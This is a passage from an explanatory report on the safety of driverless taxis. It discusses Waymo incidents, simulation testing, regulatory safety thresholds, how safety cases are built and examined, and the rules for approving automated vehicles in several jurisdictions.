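A worse case occurred in Dallas, where a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion. A remote dispatcher added to the delay by asking for an officer's identification, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the incident. Checking identity is reasonable, since an impostor should not be able to direct a taxi, but it became harmful when the taxi was blocking the road in an emergency. An analysis that considered the software and the call centre separately could easily miss that combination.

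The list of losses should therefore include harm to people who never ordered a taxi.

A Waymo tried to get past a rolling roadblock in California, which shows how the software can fail in an unfamiliar situation. In a rolling roadblock, police cars put on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to open a gap ahead where crews can clear debris or a wreck. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused the first time he met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind.

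Hogan treats this as a case of software misreading something new, though only Waymo knows whether its training or tests had included a rolling roadblock. The manoeuvre is familiar to the California Highway Patrol. Developers may not know about situations that other people handle routinely, so the easiest way to find missing entries is to show the draft list to police officers, road crews, bus drivers and tow-truck operators.

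### One hazard from start to finish

The table covers the flooded road case. Waymo has used the weather and map limits in the first row. The other protections are examples that a city and an operator might consider.

| Vehicle behaviour | Situation | Loss | Protection | How the protection could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters water too deep to cross | A storm floods a fast road | Injury, loss of the vehicle | Close flood-prone roads on the map, or pause the service | The water rises before any alert |
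| Enters water too deep to cross | A water main bursts on a dry day | Injury, loss of the vehicle | Stop and turn back whenever the depth is uncertain | The software misjudges the depth |
| Pulls over into water | The car looks for a safe stop in heavy rain | Stranded passenger | Remove low-lying car parks from the permitted stopping places | A blocked drain floods higher ground |
| Stops in the only passable lane | Water covers most of a junction | Blocked traffic, delayed fire engine | Have remote staff move the car, and send a crew if they cannot | Many cars need help at once |
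| Stops for a puddle | Ordinary rain | Rear-end collision, congestion | Test the stopping rule in shallow water as well as deep | Shallow and deep water look alike to the sensors |

Each protection needs a test before the service opens. For the first row, a city could choose a past storm and ask the operator to show the minute when its triggers would have closed each road. For the Atlanta storm of 20 May, the closures should come before 3:50 p.m., when the two hours of heavy rain began.

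### Why testing cannot cover everything

The number of possible driving situations grows quickly because conditions can combine. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness or a closed lane, have more than a million combinations, and real streets have far more than twenty conditions. Burton and McDermid observe that developers can easily foresee glare interfering with a camera, but that complex interactions between the surroundings and the system's state are difficult or impossible to predict.

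A large fleet will also miss many rare events. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs at random, on average once every 100 million miles. The fleet will meet an unusual situation about every 10,000 miles, so they will seem common. Yet after 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo has driven, it will still not have met about 1,350 of the 10,000 kinds. If each kind occurs only once in a billion miles, the fleet will not have met about 8,200 of them.

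Simulation can produce some of the events that the fleet has not encountered. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that starts with ordinary traffic modelled on real driving data and then adds dangerous events. Each kind of event has a triggering condition and a probability. For example, a simulated driver within 20 metres of a vehicle travelling at least 5 metres per second slower may rear-end it. The simulator can also change the weather or close lanes, and the surrounding traffic reacts.

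The method uses data on real crashes to keep the overall accident rate realistic while exposing the car to dangerous moments more often. According to Sun and colleagues, this speeds up estimates of the crash rate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At the lower figure, a million simulated miles would be as useful for estimating the crash rate as a billion ordinary ones.

Engineers can also use simulators to search for specific weak points. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a simulator runs navigation software through layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages. When the software breaks a safety limit, engineers learn of a new hazard and can start work on it. The method represents each scene as objects on a grid instead of a realistic image, so it can reveal a bad choice of path but not a failure to detect an obstacle on camera.

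A simulator recombines what its designers put into it. *TeraSim* can place a lane closure, a cyclist and heavy rain in the same scene, but it is unlikely to produce a rolling roadblock unless someone has programmed how patrol cars behave. A simulated flood is only as realistic as its model of how murky water looks to a camera and how hard a current pushes on a car.

Other simulators use AI to generate whole driving videos. Sun and colleagues, who developed an alternative to these simulators, report that the longer a simulation runs, the more often road users behave unrealistically and objects break the laws of physics. A good score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the driving software can handle situations the simulator cannot represent well.

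Monitoring has to continue after the service opens. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that if events on the road show that developers underestimated a risk, the company must reassess it and update the system, and in severe cases ground the fleet in the meantime. Each surprise should therefore go on the list of failures, along with any closely related ones. After San Antonio, the related entries would have included sudden storms and burst mains.

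### Human drivers in the same flood

People drive into floods and roadworks too. Electrek makes this point about floods, and in the Atlanta storm, for example, FOX 5 Atlanta reports that water completely submerged several ordinary vehicles. A film of one stuck Waymo therefore doesn't prove that the software is worse than a human driver. The submerged cars don't show that it is as good either, because far more people than Waymos were driving in Atlanta that afternoon.

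A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers would count how often each had the chance to fail, as well as how often they failed. Cameras at a flooded underpass could record every vehicle that arrived after the water became too deep, and whether it turned back, got through or stalled. Researchers would compare vehicles that arrived within the same few minutes, since the depth changes quickly. Annual injury rates per mile would not give a fair comparison, because operators withdraw their cars in the worst weather while many people keep driving, and because injury rates leave out failures such as a car blocking a junction without hitting anything.

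For roadworks, the equivalent figure is the share of vehicles passing a lane closure that enter the closed lane. For hand signals, it is the share that move against an officer's order.

These figures need large samples. Suppose that 2% of human drivers who reach the flooded underpass get stuck, and so does one of the ten robotaxis that reach it. The robotaxis' rate looks five times as high, but ten cars with the human failure rate would produce at least one stuck car 18% of the time. Researchers would need to pool data from many storms and several cities to tell whether the rates really differ, and operators would need to report every car that entered deep water, including those that got out by themselves.

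## Deciding how safe is safe enough

If the pooled data showed that robotaxis get stuck in floods half as often as human drivers do, a city would still have to decide whether that is safe enough. The answer depends on which drivers the city uses for comparison and whether the company could cheaply have prevented the remaining failures. Laws and engineering standards use four main thresholds, and a car can pass one while failing another.

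### Four thresholds

The most familiar threshold, which engineers call a positive risk balance, is that driverless cars should do less harm than human drivers do on average. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017. Waymo appears to meet it for ordinary crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* reports that IIHS found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

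The average for human drivers includes some very bad driving. In a talk, Koopman (2024) attributed 28% of road deaths to alcohol or drugs and 26% to speeding, and put 60-year-old drivers at about 3.5 times as safe as 16-year-olds. A robotaxi that only matches the average is therefore worse than a sober, experienced driver. Risk also depends on the type of road. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*).

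New equipment can also hide bad software. Automatic emergency braking might make a new robotaxi crash less often than the average 12-year-old car, even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle.

Britain has chosen a more demanding comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. The careful-driver standard excludes drunk and reckless drivers. But ordinary crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, so somebody has to judge what a careful driver would have done.

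Comparing a driverless taxi with typical drivers can give a very different result from comparing it with a careful driver, as an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows. A remote assistant gave a Waymo a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus whose stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus. The Waymo's behaviour was common on that street that morning, but a careful driver would have waited.

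The United States and the European Union mainly use a third threshold, the absence of unreasonable risk. Nolte and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 leaves the meaning of "unreasonable" to society's moral concepts, so the standard gives no number. American regulators consider how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the manufacturer could feasibly remove the risk. NHTSA applies the test through recalls, to one dangerous behaviour at a time and often only after several incidents. This suits a fault such as driving into floods, but it does little to help a city decide whether a service should open. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares the threshold to non-poisonous food, which may still be inedible.

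British safety regulation often requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. A company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The requirement becomes stricter as protections get cheaper. However, it depends on cost estimates, which the company is usually best placed to make but has a reason to exaggerate. Without a separate limit on total risk, it could also permit a car that is more dangerous than a human driver if every remaining improvement is too expensive.

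Whichever threshold a regulator picks becomes the main claim that the company's safety case has to support.

### The case for starting early

A strict threshold also does harm, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes while a regulator holds back a somewhat safer car. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for estimating that harm. Its inputs include how widely people adopt the cars, how the cars affect the amount of travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can be upgraded.

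The two researchers, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared three policies across hundreds of possible futures. One policy allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the short term, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all of the futures, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

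The case for starting early depends on the early cars improving after launch. As a simplified example, suppose 35,000 people die on a country's roads each year, roughly the American figure when RAND did its work, and robotaxis do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save about 350 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save about 3,150. If the early cars never improved, a country that waited ten years for the safer ones would make up for the lives lost by waiting about 15 months after introducing them. The case for starting early is strongest if companies can only learn what they need on real roads, because waiting would then delay the safer cars too.

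It also assumes that a regulator can tell whether a car is 10% safer. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. At that rate, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 95% confidence would take roughly 25 billion miles, more than 100 times what Waymo has driven. A regulator would have to rely on less serious crashes and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

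Finally, starting early could delay the benefits if an immature service has a terrible crash and the public turns against the technology. One badly handled crash can stop a service, as happened when Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in San Francisco.

### Why a better average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. He and the lawyer William Widen agree that robotaxis should do less harm than human drivers, but argue that this is only one of several conditions.

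One of their concerns is who bears the remaining risk. They cite an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the pedestrians may get no benefit from the technology that has made their streets more dangerous. Children and road workers could also face more danger without benefiting. A regulator that publishes only the total would miss these increases in risk for particular groups.

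They also argue that a good record does not excuse negligent driving. In their view, a driver who runs a red light and kills someone is not innocent because she drove well for 40 years, and saving a thousand lives does not excuse one homicide. They want courts to hold the software to the standard of care that applies to people, and to hold the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. American law has not settled that question.

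But legal fault is a poor measure of safety by itself. Suppose a fleet brakes for no visible reason, and other drivers run into the back of it twice as often as they hit ordinary cars. The driver behind may be legally at fault every time, but the robotaxis are still causing extra crashes. Koopman and Widen therefore want a company to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

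Known defects can also recur. Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 over closed freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026), but California banned them from freeways in November after more encounters with such zones on Highway 101 (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*, 2026). NHTSA is also investigating whether the cars still pass stopped school buses despite the 2025 recall (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo has said it is confident that it does better than people around school buses, but Koopman replies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the available data suggest it may be about ten times worse.

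Supporters of early deployment can reasonably answer Goodall's example by pointing out that a government that rejects the trade lets 900 more people die. Those people matter as much as the 100 pedestrians, even though nobody can name them in advance. Koopman and Widen can reply that governments rarely face such a stark choice, because engineers can often remove a pattern of harm once they have found it.

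If the repair is quick, both sides should want it done before the service expands, since it saves lives on either view. The two views conflict when the repair is slow and the service has to stop in the meantime. Some passengers who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway will travel with a human driver instead, which may be more dangerous on average. A regulator should estimate how people will travel during a ban. It can also limit the added danger by banning the cars only from the roads where the defect matters.

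In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman also predicts that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. In the Cruise case, a human-driven car hit the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. A human driver might also have failed to stop in time. But the robotaxi then set off again with her trapped underneath, and almost any human driver would have remembered that she was there.

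He imagines robotaxis cutting annual road deaths from 40,000 to 40, with the remaining 40 all horrific deaths that no human driver would have caused. He doubts the public would easily accept this. He may be right, but public anger would not make 40 deaths worse than 40,000. His prediction is a reason for companies to prepare for such crashes and be honest about them, but a weaker reason for a regulator to keep the cars off the road.

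### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned left and drove on with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

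Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the estimate is right, the software's quick reaction mattered a great deal, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The Robot Report notes that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo has not released the video.

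The model begins once the girl is visible, so it does not address how fast the car should have been going before then. That speed made a large difference. With constant braking, the starting speed squared minus the final speed squared is proportional to the braking distance. For the Waymo:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

Equally hard braking over the same distance would have stopped a car traveling at about 16 mph, so driving just over 1 mph slower would have avoided contact.

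This calculation assumes that braking began at the same distance from the girl and that she moved in the same way. The reported speeds are rounded, so the answer could be off by about half a mile per hour in either direction. A slower car would travel a shorter distance before its brakes took effect, so the true threshold may be slightly higher.

A human driver would have needed to go slower still. The human driver in Waymo's model loses much less speed than the Waymo did because she starts braking later. If she brakes just as hard, she covers nearly two-thirds of the Waymo's braking distance before she begins to slow down, so she would have to approach at about 12 mph to stop in time.

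The disagreement is therefore about whether a careful driver would have chosen 12 mph or less on that street. Koopman thinks a careful driver would have slowed down in the chaos of drop-off or taken another route, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which a driver could have seen before the girl appeared.

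In Waymo's favour, the car was travelling at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit. Police said the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*. Hindsight also makes slower driving look more obviously right than it was. Almost any collision of this kind would have been avoided at some lower speed, so the calculation alone cannot show that 17 mph was careless.

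The speed limit isn't enough to judge whether the car's speed was safe either. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. If the zone had extended past the queue and the car had kept to 15 mph, it would probably have stopped just short of her. Cities can check whether their school zones end before the place where parents queue.

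Each threshold leads to a different question about the collision:

| Threshold | Question about Santa Monica | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Do Waymos hit children near schools less often than people do? | Crashes per trip through a school zone, for both |
| Careful and competent driver | How fast would a careful driver have passed that queue? | Judgements by driving examiners who see the video but not the collision |
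| Absence of unreasonable risk | Is the software's behaviour around schools a safety defect? | The car's rules for school zones, and similar incidents |
| As low as reasonably practicable | What would it cost to slow down or avoid the street at drop-off? | The added journey time |

For the last question, slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 200 metres would add 11 seconds to a trip. That is a small delay if the software can recognise when it needs to slow down, though a rule that slowed every car near every school all day would cause more delay overall.

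NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. It asked Waymo how often its cars drive through school zones, how the company maps them and how it determines the speed limit. It also asked for video of at least the 30 seconds before contact. The published version of Waymo's reply includes the questions but leaves the answers blank.

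When the NTSB released its preliminary report on 3 March, it had not yet determined a probable cause. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December. A city can act before they do by measuring how fast people drive past its schools at drop-off, deciding what speed it considers careful there, and asking operators to show that their cars keep to it.

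## Writing and examining the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Without one, a city that asks an operator to show that its cars drive carefully near schools may receive thousands of test results and no explanation of why they show that the service is safe. Other industries have turned to safety cases for unfamiliar technology or after disasters such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform, according to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which sets out Waymo's method.

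### From the top claim down to the evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose a car stopped for a crossing guard in all 200 tests, and the company claims that its cars stop for crossing guards. In its argument, the company has to explain why the tests resemble real school crossings. If every test took place at noon in dry weather, the claim may be false even though the results are genuine.

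The writer starts with a top claim, such as "this service poses no unreasonable risk to people in Phoenix". The wording depends on the safety threshold that applies there. She breaks the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. She also records her assumptions, such as that remote assistants answer within a minute. If she has doubts, she records those too, with her answer to each.

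Work on the safety case should begin early. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) find that carmakers widely treat the safety argument as a task for the end of development. The researchers favour an older scheme, with a preliminary version once the requirements are settled, an interim version after the first design and tests, and a full version before the vehicle enters service. Engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. Loba and colleagues link this bias to serious incidents in aviation. A robotaxi's safety case could end up with long chapters on ordinary traffic, where data are plentiful, and only a page on roadworks.

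UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, centres on the safety case. As Favarò and colleagues quote it, the standard requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for a given application in a given environment, so a case for Phoenix does not automatically hold in London. UL 4600 lists a minimum set of topics for the company to consider but lets it choose how to present the argument. It also defines acceptable risk by the overall level set in the safety case, so an examiner told that a company conforms to UL 4600 should still ask what level the company chose.

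Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method, Assurance 2.0, requires writers to look for reasons they might be wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains its main additions. A defeater is a counterargument that the company must either answer or openly accept as residual risk. A side claim justifies a step in the reasoning, such as the assumption that a list of smaller claims is complete. The goal is a case that no credible new information would overturn, though a company can only approach this goal on public roads.

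A writer can still choose weak counterarguments that are easy to rebut. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, acknowledge that the method has no standard way to check that the case covers every relevant concern. They suggest reviewing each phase of development under six headings: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. Under "people", for example, a writer considering roadworks might note that a worker sometimes waves traffic into a coned-off lane, and that the car should then enter it.

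### What Waymo publishes about its own case

The top goal of Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues sort hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving or the running of the service, which includes remote assistance. For each test method, the case has to show that the pass mark is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it. Waymo writes the arguments in ordinary language in a table, with one column for limitations and another for counterarguments. The writer has to state the alternatives to her approach and why she rejected them.

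One of these methods compares the car with a model of an attentive human driver in simulated conflicts, but only in conflicts that another road user starts. A car could therefore get a perfect score and still drive into roadworks, so the limitations column is worth reading first.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether new software is ready. Three concern the system as a whole: hazard analysis, cybersecurity and checks against the written requirements. Six concern driving: collision avoidance, the predicted crash rate, improper stops and strandings, road rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injury. The other three concern how the company handles problems: it judges software bugs by their worst plausible outcome, tracks known risks until someone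 resolves them, and monitors the cars in service.

The road-rules criterion comes closest to covering closed lanes. Waymo turns each rule into testable requirements, sets minimum scores for groups of situations, and compares the car's rate of violations or successes with a target.

Each method has an owner who reports on the new release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with limits, such as excluding driving in dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage, favouring some cities over others or sending the software to a few cars first. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

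Some room for judgement is sensible, because nobody has a formula for adding the risk of hacking to a crash rate. But it leaves outsiders unable to tell which results would have kept the cars off the road. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents its disclosure as the most detailed by any company in the industry, yet omits all numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that companies and regulators must first agree on what to measure. They also report that Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation. A regulator could ask to see, in confidence, the targets for the last freeway release, the date the board approved them and the scores that followed.

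Both papers describe methods, and neither contains the safety case itself.

### One branch: staying out of closed lanes

Suppose an operator wants to run on freeways and has to support the claim that "the vehicle does not enter closed lanes". It must first make the claim precise, a step that Assurance 2.0 calls concretion. It has to define "closed", since a lane may be closed by cones, a barrier, an illuminated arrow or a patrol car parked across it. No amount of testing could prove that a car never enters a closed lane, so the operator might instead claim that, on the freeways it serves, its cars wrongly enter a closed lane less than once in every 10,000 closures they meet.

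The next step is decomposition, which means breaking the claim into parts:

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows about planned closures before it arrives | Monitoring in service: the road authority's closure log, compared with the times when the car's map changed | A crew starts early, or police close a lane after a crash |
| The car detects the closure without help from the map | Closed-course runs with real cones and signs, at night and in rain | Traffic has knocked the cones over |
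| The car works out which lanes are closed | Supervised miles through real roadworks, with a safety driver | Old lane markings contradict the cones |
| The car leaves the lane in time | Simulation of heavy traffic, checked against closed-course runs at freeway speed | Nobody lets the car merge |
| If the car enters anyway, it stops clear of workers and staff find out at once | Closed-course drills, then monitoring in service | The software has not recognised the closure, so it sends no alert |

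The operator also needs a side claim that these five parts cover every way a taxi could enter a closed lane. Road crews are the best people to challenge this claim.

Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. Simulation can repeat a difficult merge thousands of times, but it may misrepresent how a fallen cone looks to a camera. Assurance 2.0 calls using simulated merges as evidence about real ones a substitution, and this needs its own justification. To help justify it, the operator could recreate its closed-course runs in the simulator and check that the car does the same thing in both. Closed-course runs use real cones but include few unexpected events. Supervised miles include more of them, but a good safety driver takes over before the car reaches the cones, so the operator must work out what would have happened without her.

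Then comes the calculation. If cars pass *n* closures without entering any, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, it needs

3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 ÷ 10,000

or 30,000 closures without a single entry. One entry would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

Fifty test cars that each pass 20 closures a night would make 30,000 passes in a month. But if all 50 pass the same roadworks, they cover only 20 different layouts a night, and covering 30,000 would take about four years. Repeat passes still add some evidence because traffic and light vary, so the time needed is somewhere between a month and four years. An operator that cannot wait could claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 at launch, which takes 3,000 clean passes, and limit its freeway mileage while it gathers the rest.

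The doubt in the table's last row is the most serious because it affects the count of entries. A car that does not detect a closure will record an ordinary drive, so "no entries" may only mean that the software detected none. The operator has to count entries in a way that does not depend on the car's perception. It could compare the cars' recorded positions with the road authority's closure log, and add reports from the highway patrol and road crews. Without such a check, an examiner should treat the claim as unsupported, however many miles the cars have driven without a recorded entry.

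### Testing somebody else's case

An examiner can start by checking where the evidence comes from. Results from closures on a wide, dry freeway in Phoenix may be weak evidence of how the car will handle a closure on a narrow elevated road in fog. Favarò and colleagues recognise the problem, noting that two cities can both fall within the permitted range of rainfall and still get different amounts of rain. The examiner should ask for a table of the number of closures passed, broken down by city, type of road, hour and weather. Where a cell is empty, the company is relying on results from elsewhere and should explain to her why they apply.

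Assumptions are harder to spot because they are often true when the company writes them down. One assumption in the closed-lane branch is that the road authority publishes planned closures before its crews put out the cones. That could change with a new contractor without anyone at the operator noticing. Each important assumption needs a measurement, a limit and a named person who must act when the measurement crosses the limit. For example, the operator might take its cars off freeways at night if more than 2% of closures reached the map late in any week.

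The developer usually chooses the tests, and it will choose situations its engineers have thought about. An examiner can draw 50 past closures at random from the road authority's log and ask the operator to reproduce them. If the car fails on 5% of real layouts, this sample has about a 92% chance of revealing at least one failure. The examiner should not disclose the sample until the software is final, or the engineers may tune the car to pass it.

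She should also check whether a claim about one behaviour rests on the average record. Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence about common collisions but almost no evidence about whether its cars stay out of closed lanes. The reported cases of its cars entering closed lanes caused no crashes, so the crash rate would look just as good if there had been ten times as many cases.

### A document written to persuade

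The company that writes the case usually wants to launch the service. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. Favarò and colleagues agree that this is a danger and give it as a reason for Waymo's column of counterarguments. They also concede that how well a case is argued does not show how good the driving system is. Loba and colleagues count protection from liability among the main reasons for having a safety argument, and a company preparing for court may also be reluctant to write down its doubts.

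A written safety case is still useful, despite these good reasons to distrust a polished one, because critics can challenge specific steps in its argument. Without one, a regulator would have to rely on checklists and crash statistics. A checklist can confirm that the company tested its radar without revealing that nobody considered fallen cones.

Independent assessment is the most important remedy. At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the test methods write the case, the people responsible for those methods check it, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them are inside the company. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders validate the case, and that a registry keep each approved version so regulators can compare them. An outside assessor whom the company pays and can replace also has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better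 for the regulator to choose the assessor, even if the company pays.

Publishing a summary of the safety case would let people with local knowledge find gaps in it. The summary does not need to reveal source code or security weaknesses. A useful one would list the main claims, the conditions under which they hold, the remaining doubts and the events that would make the company stop the service.

The case also has to change with the software. When Waymo reviews a release, it combines results from the new version with data from earlier versions that it still considers relevant. An examiner should ask why each older result still applies. For instance, a change to how the car merges requires new evidence that the car leaves a closing lane in time, but does not affect the comparison between the map and the closure log. Failures on the road also count as new evidence. After Waymo's June 2026 recall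 over closed construction zones, any claim that its cars stay out of them should have been marked unsupported until the company had tested a remedy.

### What learned driving models make harder

When driving software had a separate module for each task, testers could show a cone detector 100,000 recorded images and count the cones it missed. An end-to-end model learns to turn sensor readings into a driving path in one step, and it may never produce a separate output that means "this lane is closed". This makes it hard to test how well the model detects a closure and works out which lanes it covers separately from how well it drives. Engineers can train the model to display what it has recognised, but they need evidence that its driving depends on what it displays.

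When Burton and McDermid wrote about the safety of automated driving in January 2023, they left out end-to-end learning because it raised too many open questions. Wayve's supervised cars in London now use end-to-end learning.

Nolte and colleagues point out that a small change in the input to a learned model can produce a large change in its output. A car that handles a row of cones correctly might fail if one cone stands half a metre to the left, so testers need to try many slight variations of each layout. Engineers who retrain one large model to fix its behaviour in roadworks may also change how it treats cyclists, so they may need to renew evidence in other branches of the safety case. But Nolte and colleagues also argue that much of the difficulty comes from the variety of the real world, which would be a problem for hand-written software too.

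Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn images and words into driving actions, so they can follow spoken or written instructions. This creates a hazard that older safety cases did not have to cover. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it. The paper offers two reusable arguments, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it accepts safe ones. Both cover ordinary situations such as junctions, overtaking and U-turns.

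The safety case covers SimLingo, a research system that drives with a camera inside a simulator. Its top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe, therefore holds only in the simulator, a limit recorded in the case. For a real taxi, the closed-lane branch would need to include another doubt, that a passenger stuck in a queue at roadworks might tell the car to use the empty lane.

These models can also explain their actions in words, which may reassure passengers, but an examiner should test the explanations like any other output. If the car reports seeing the cones and then drives between them, its explanation is not evidence of safe driving.

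### Who must see the case

Under American self-certification, no federal official has to read a safety case before a service opens. In 2021 Waymo proposed that companies certify a detailed safety case themselves as a first step towards federal rules, according to Favarò and colleagues. The proposal would require companies to write a safety case but not to convince an examiner before launch.

Federal officials can audit a vehicle's certification after the company has made it, as NHTSA began doing on the Cybercab's first day of service. The agency estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. It is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, and how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to a car without the usual manual controls. A finding in Tesla's favour would settle whether the company certified the vehicle properly, but not whether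 the software drives safely. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome by early December.

States can ask for more. A Waymo filing with the California Public Utilities Commission includes the state's approval letter of 21 November 2025 and a map of the approved operating area. An earlier filing contains a revised passenger safety plan. A city can learn from these documents where the cars may go and how Waymo plans to look after riders, but not why the driving is safe.

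The European Union requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before sale. Under its 2022 regulation, authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and test results, including simulation results, and the manufacturer must report data from vehicles in use. The regulation takes human driving as its baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds it unclear how the regulation deals with concerns beyond accident statistics. One such concern might be a car that delays a fire engine without hitting anything.

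The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They require a safety case, a safety management system, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (*ADS*, 2026, on the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs). One of the officials leading the work said during drafting that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests (session notes on GlobalAutoRegs). The car must drive at least as well as a competent human (WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Much will therefore depend on how strict each examiner is. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft in the spring, and a UN working group was due to consider it in September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

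The rules come in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The EU can adopt such regulations as requirements or as alternatives to its own law (European Commission, 2025). The other form, a global technical regulation, has to be written into national law and can work with self-certification, according to the security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The United States could therefore require a safety case and still let manufacturers judge their own. According to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the rules take effect in January 2027, but WAM expected them to take effect about a month after adoption.

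| Rules | Who examines the safety argument before launch | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nobody has to | Self-certification continues, with no announced result from the Cybercab audit |
| European Union | The approval authority | The 2022 regulation applies |
| UN Regulation 185 | The approval authority in each country that applies it | Adopted, and expected to take effect in January 2027 |
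| UN global technical regulation | Depends on national law | Adopted, but countries must put it into their own law |
| Britain | National government, when it authorises a vehicle | Permit rules in force since May, with no permits issued by mid-November |

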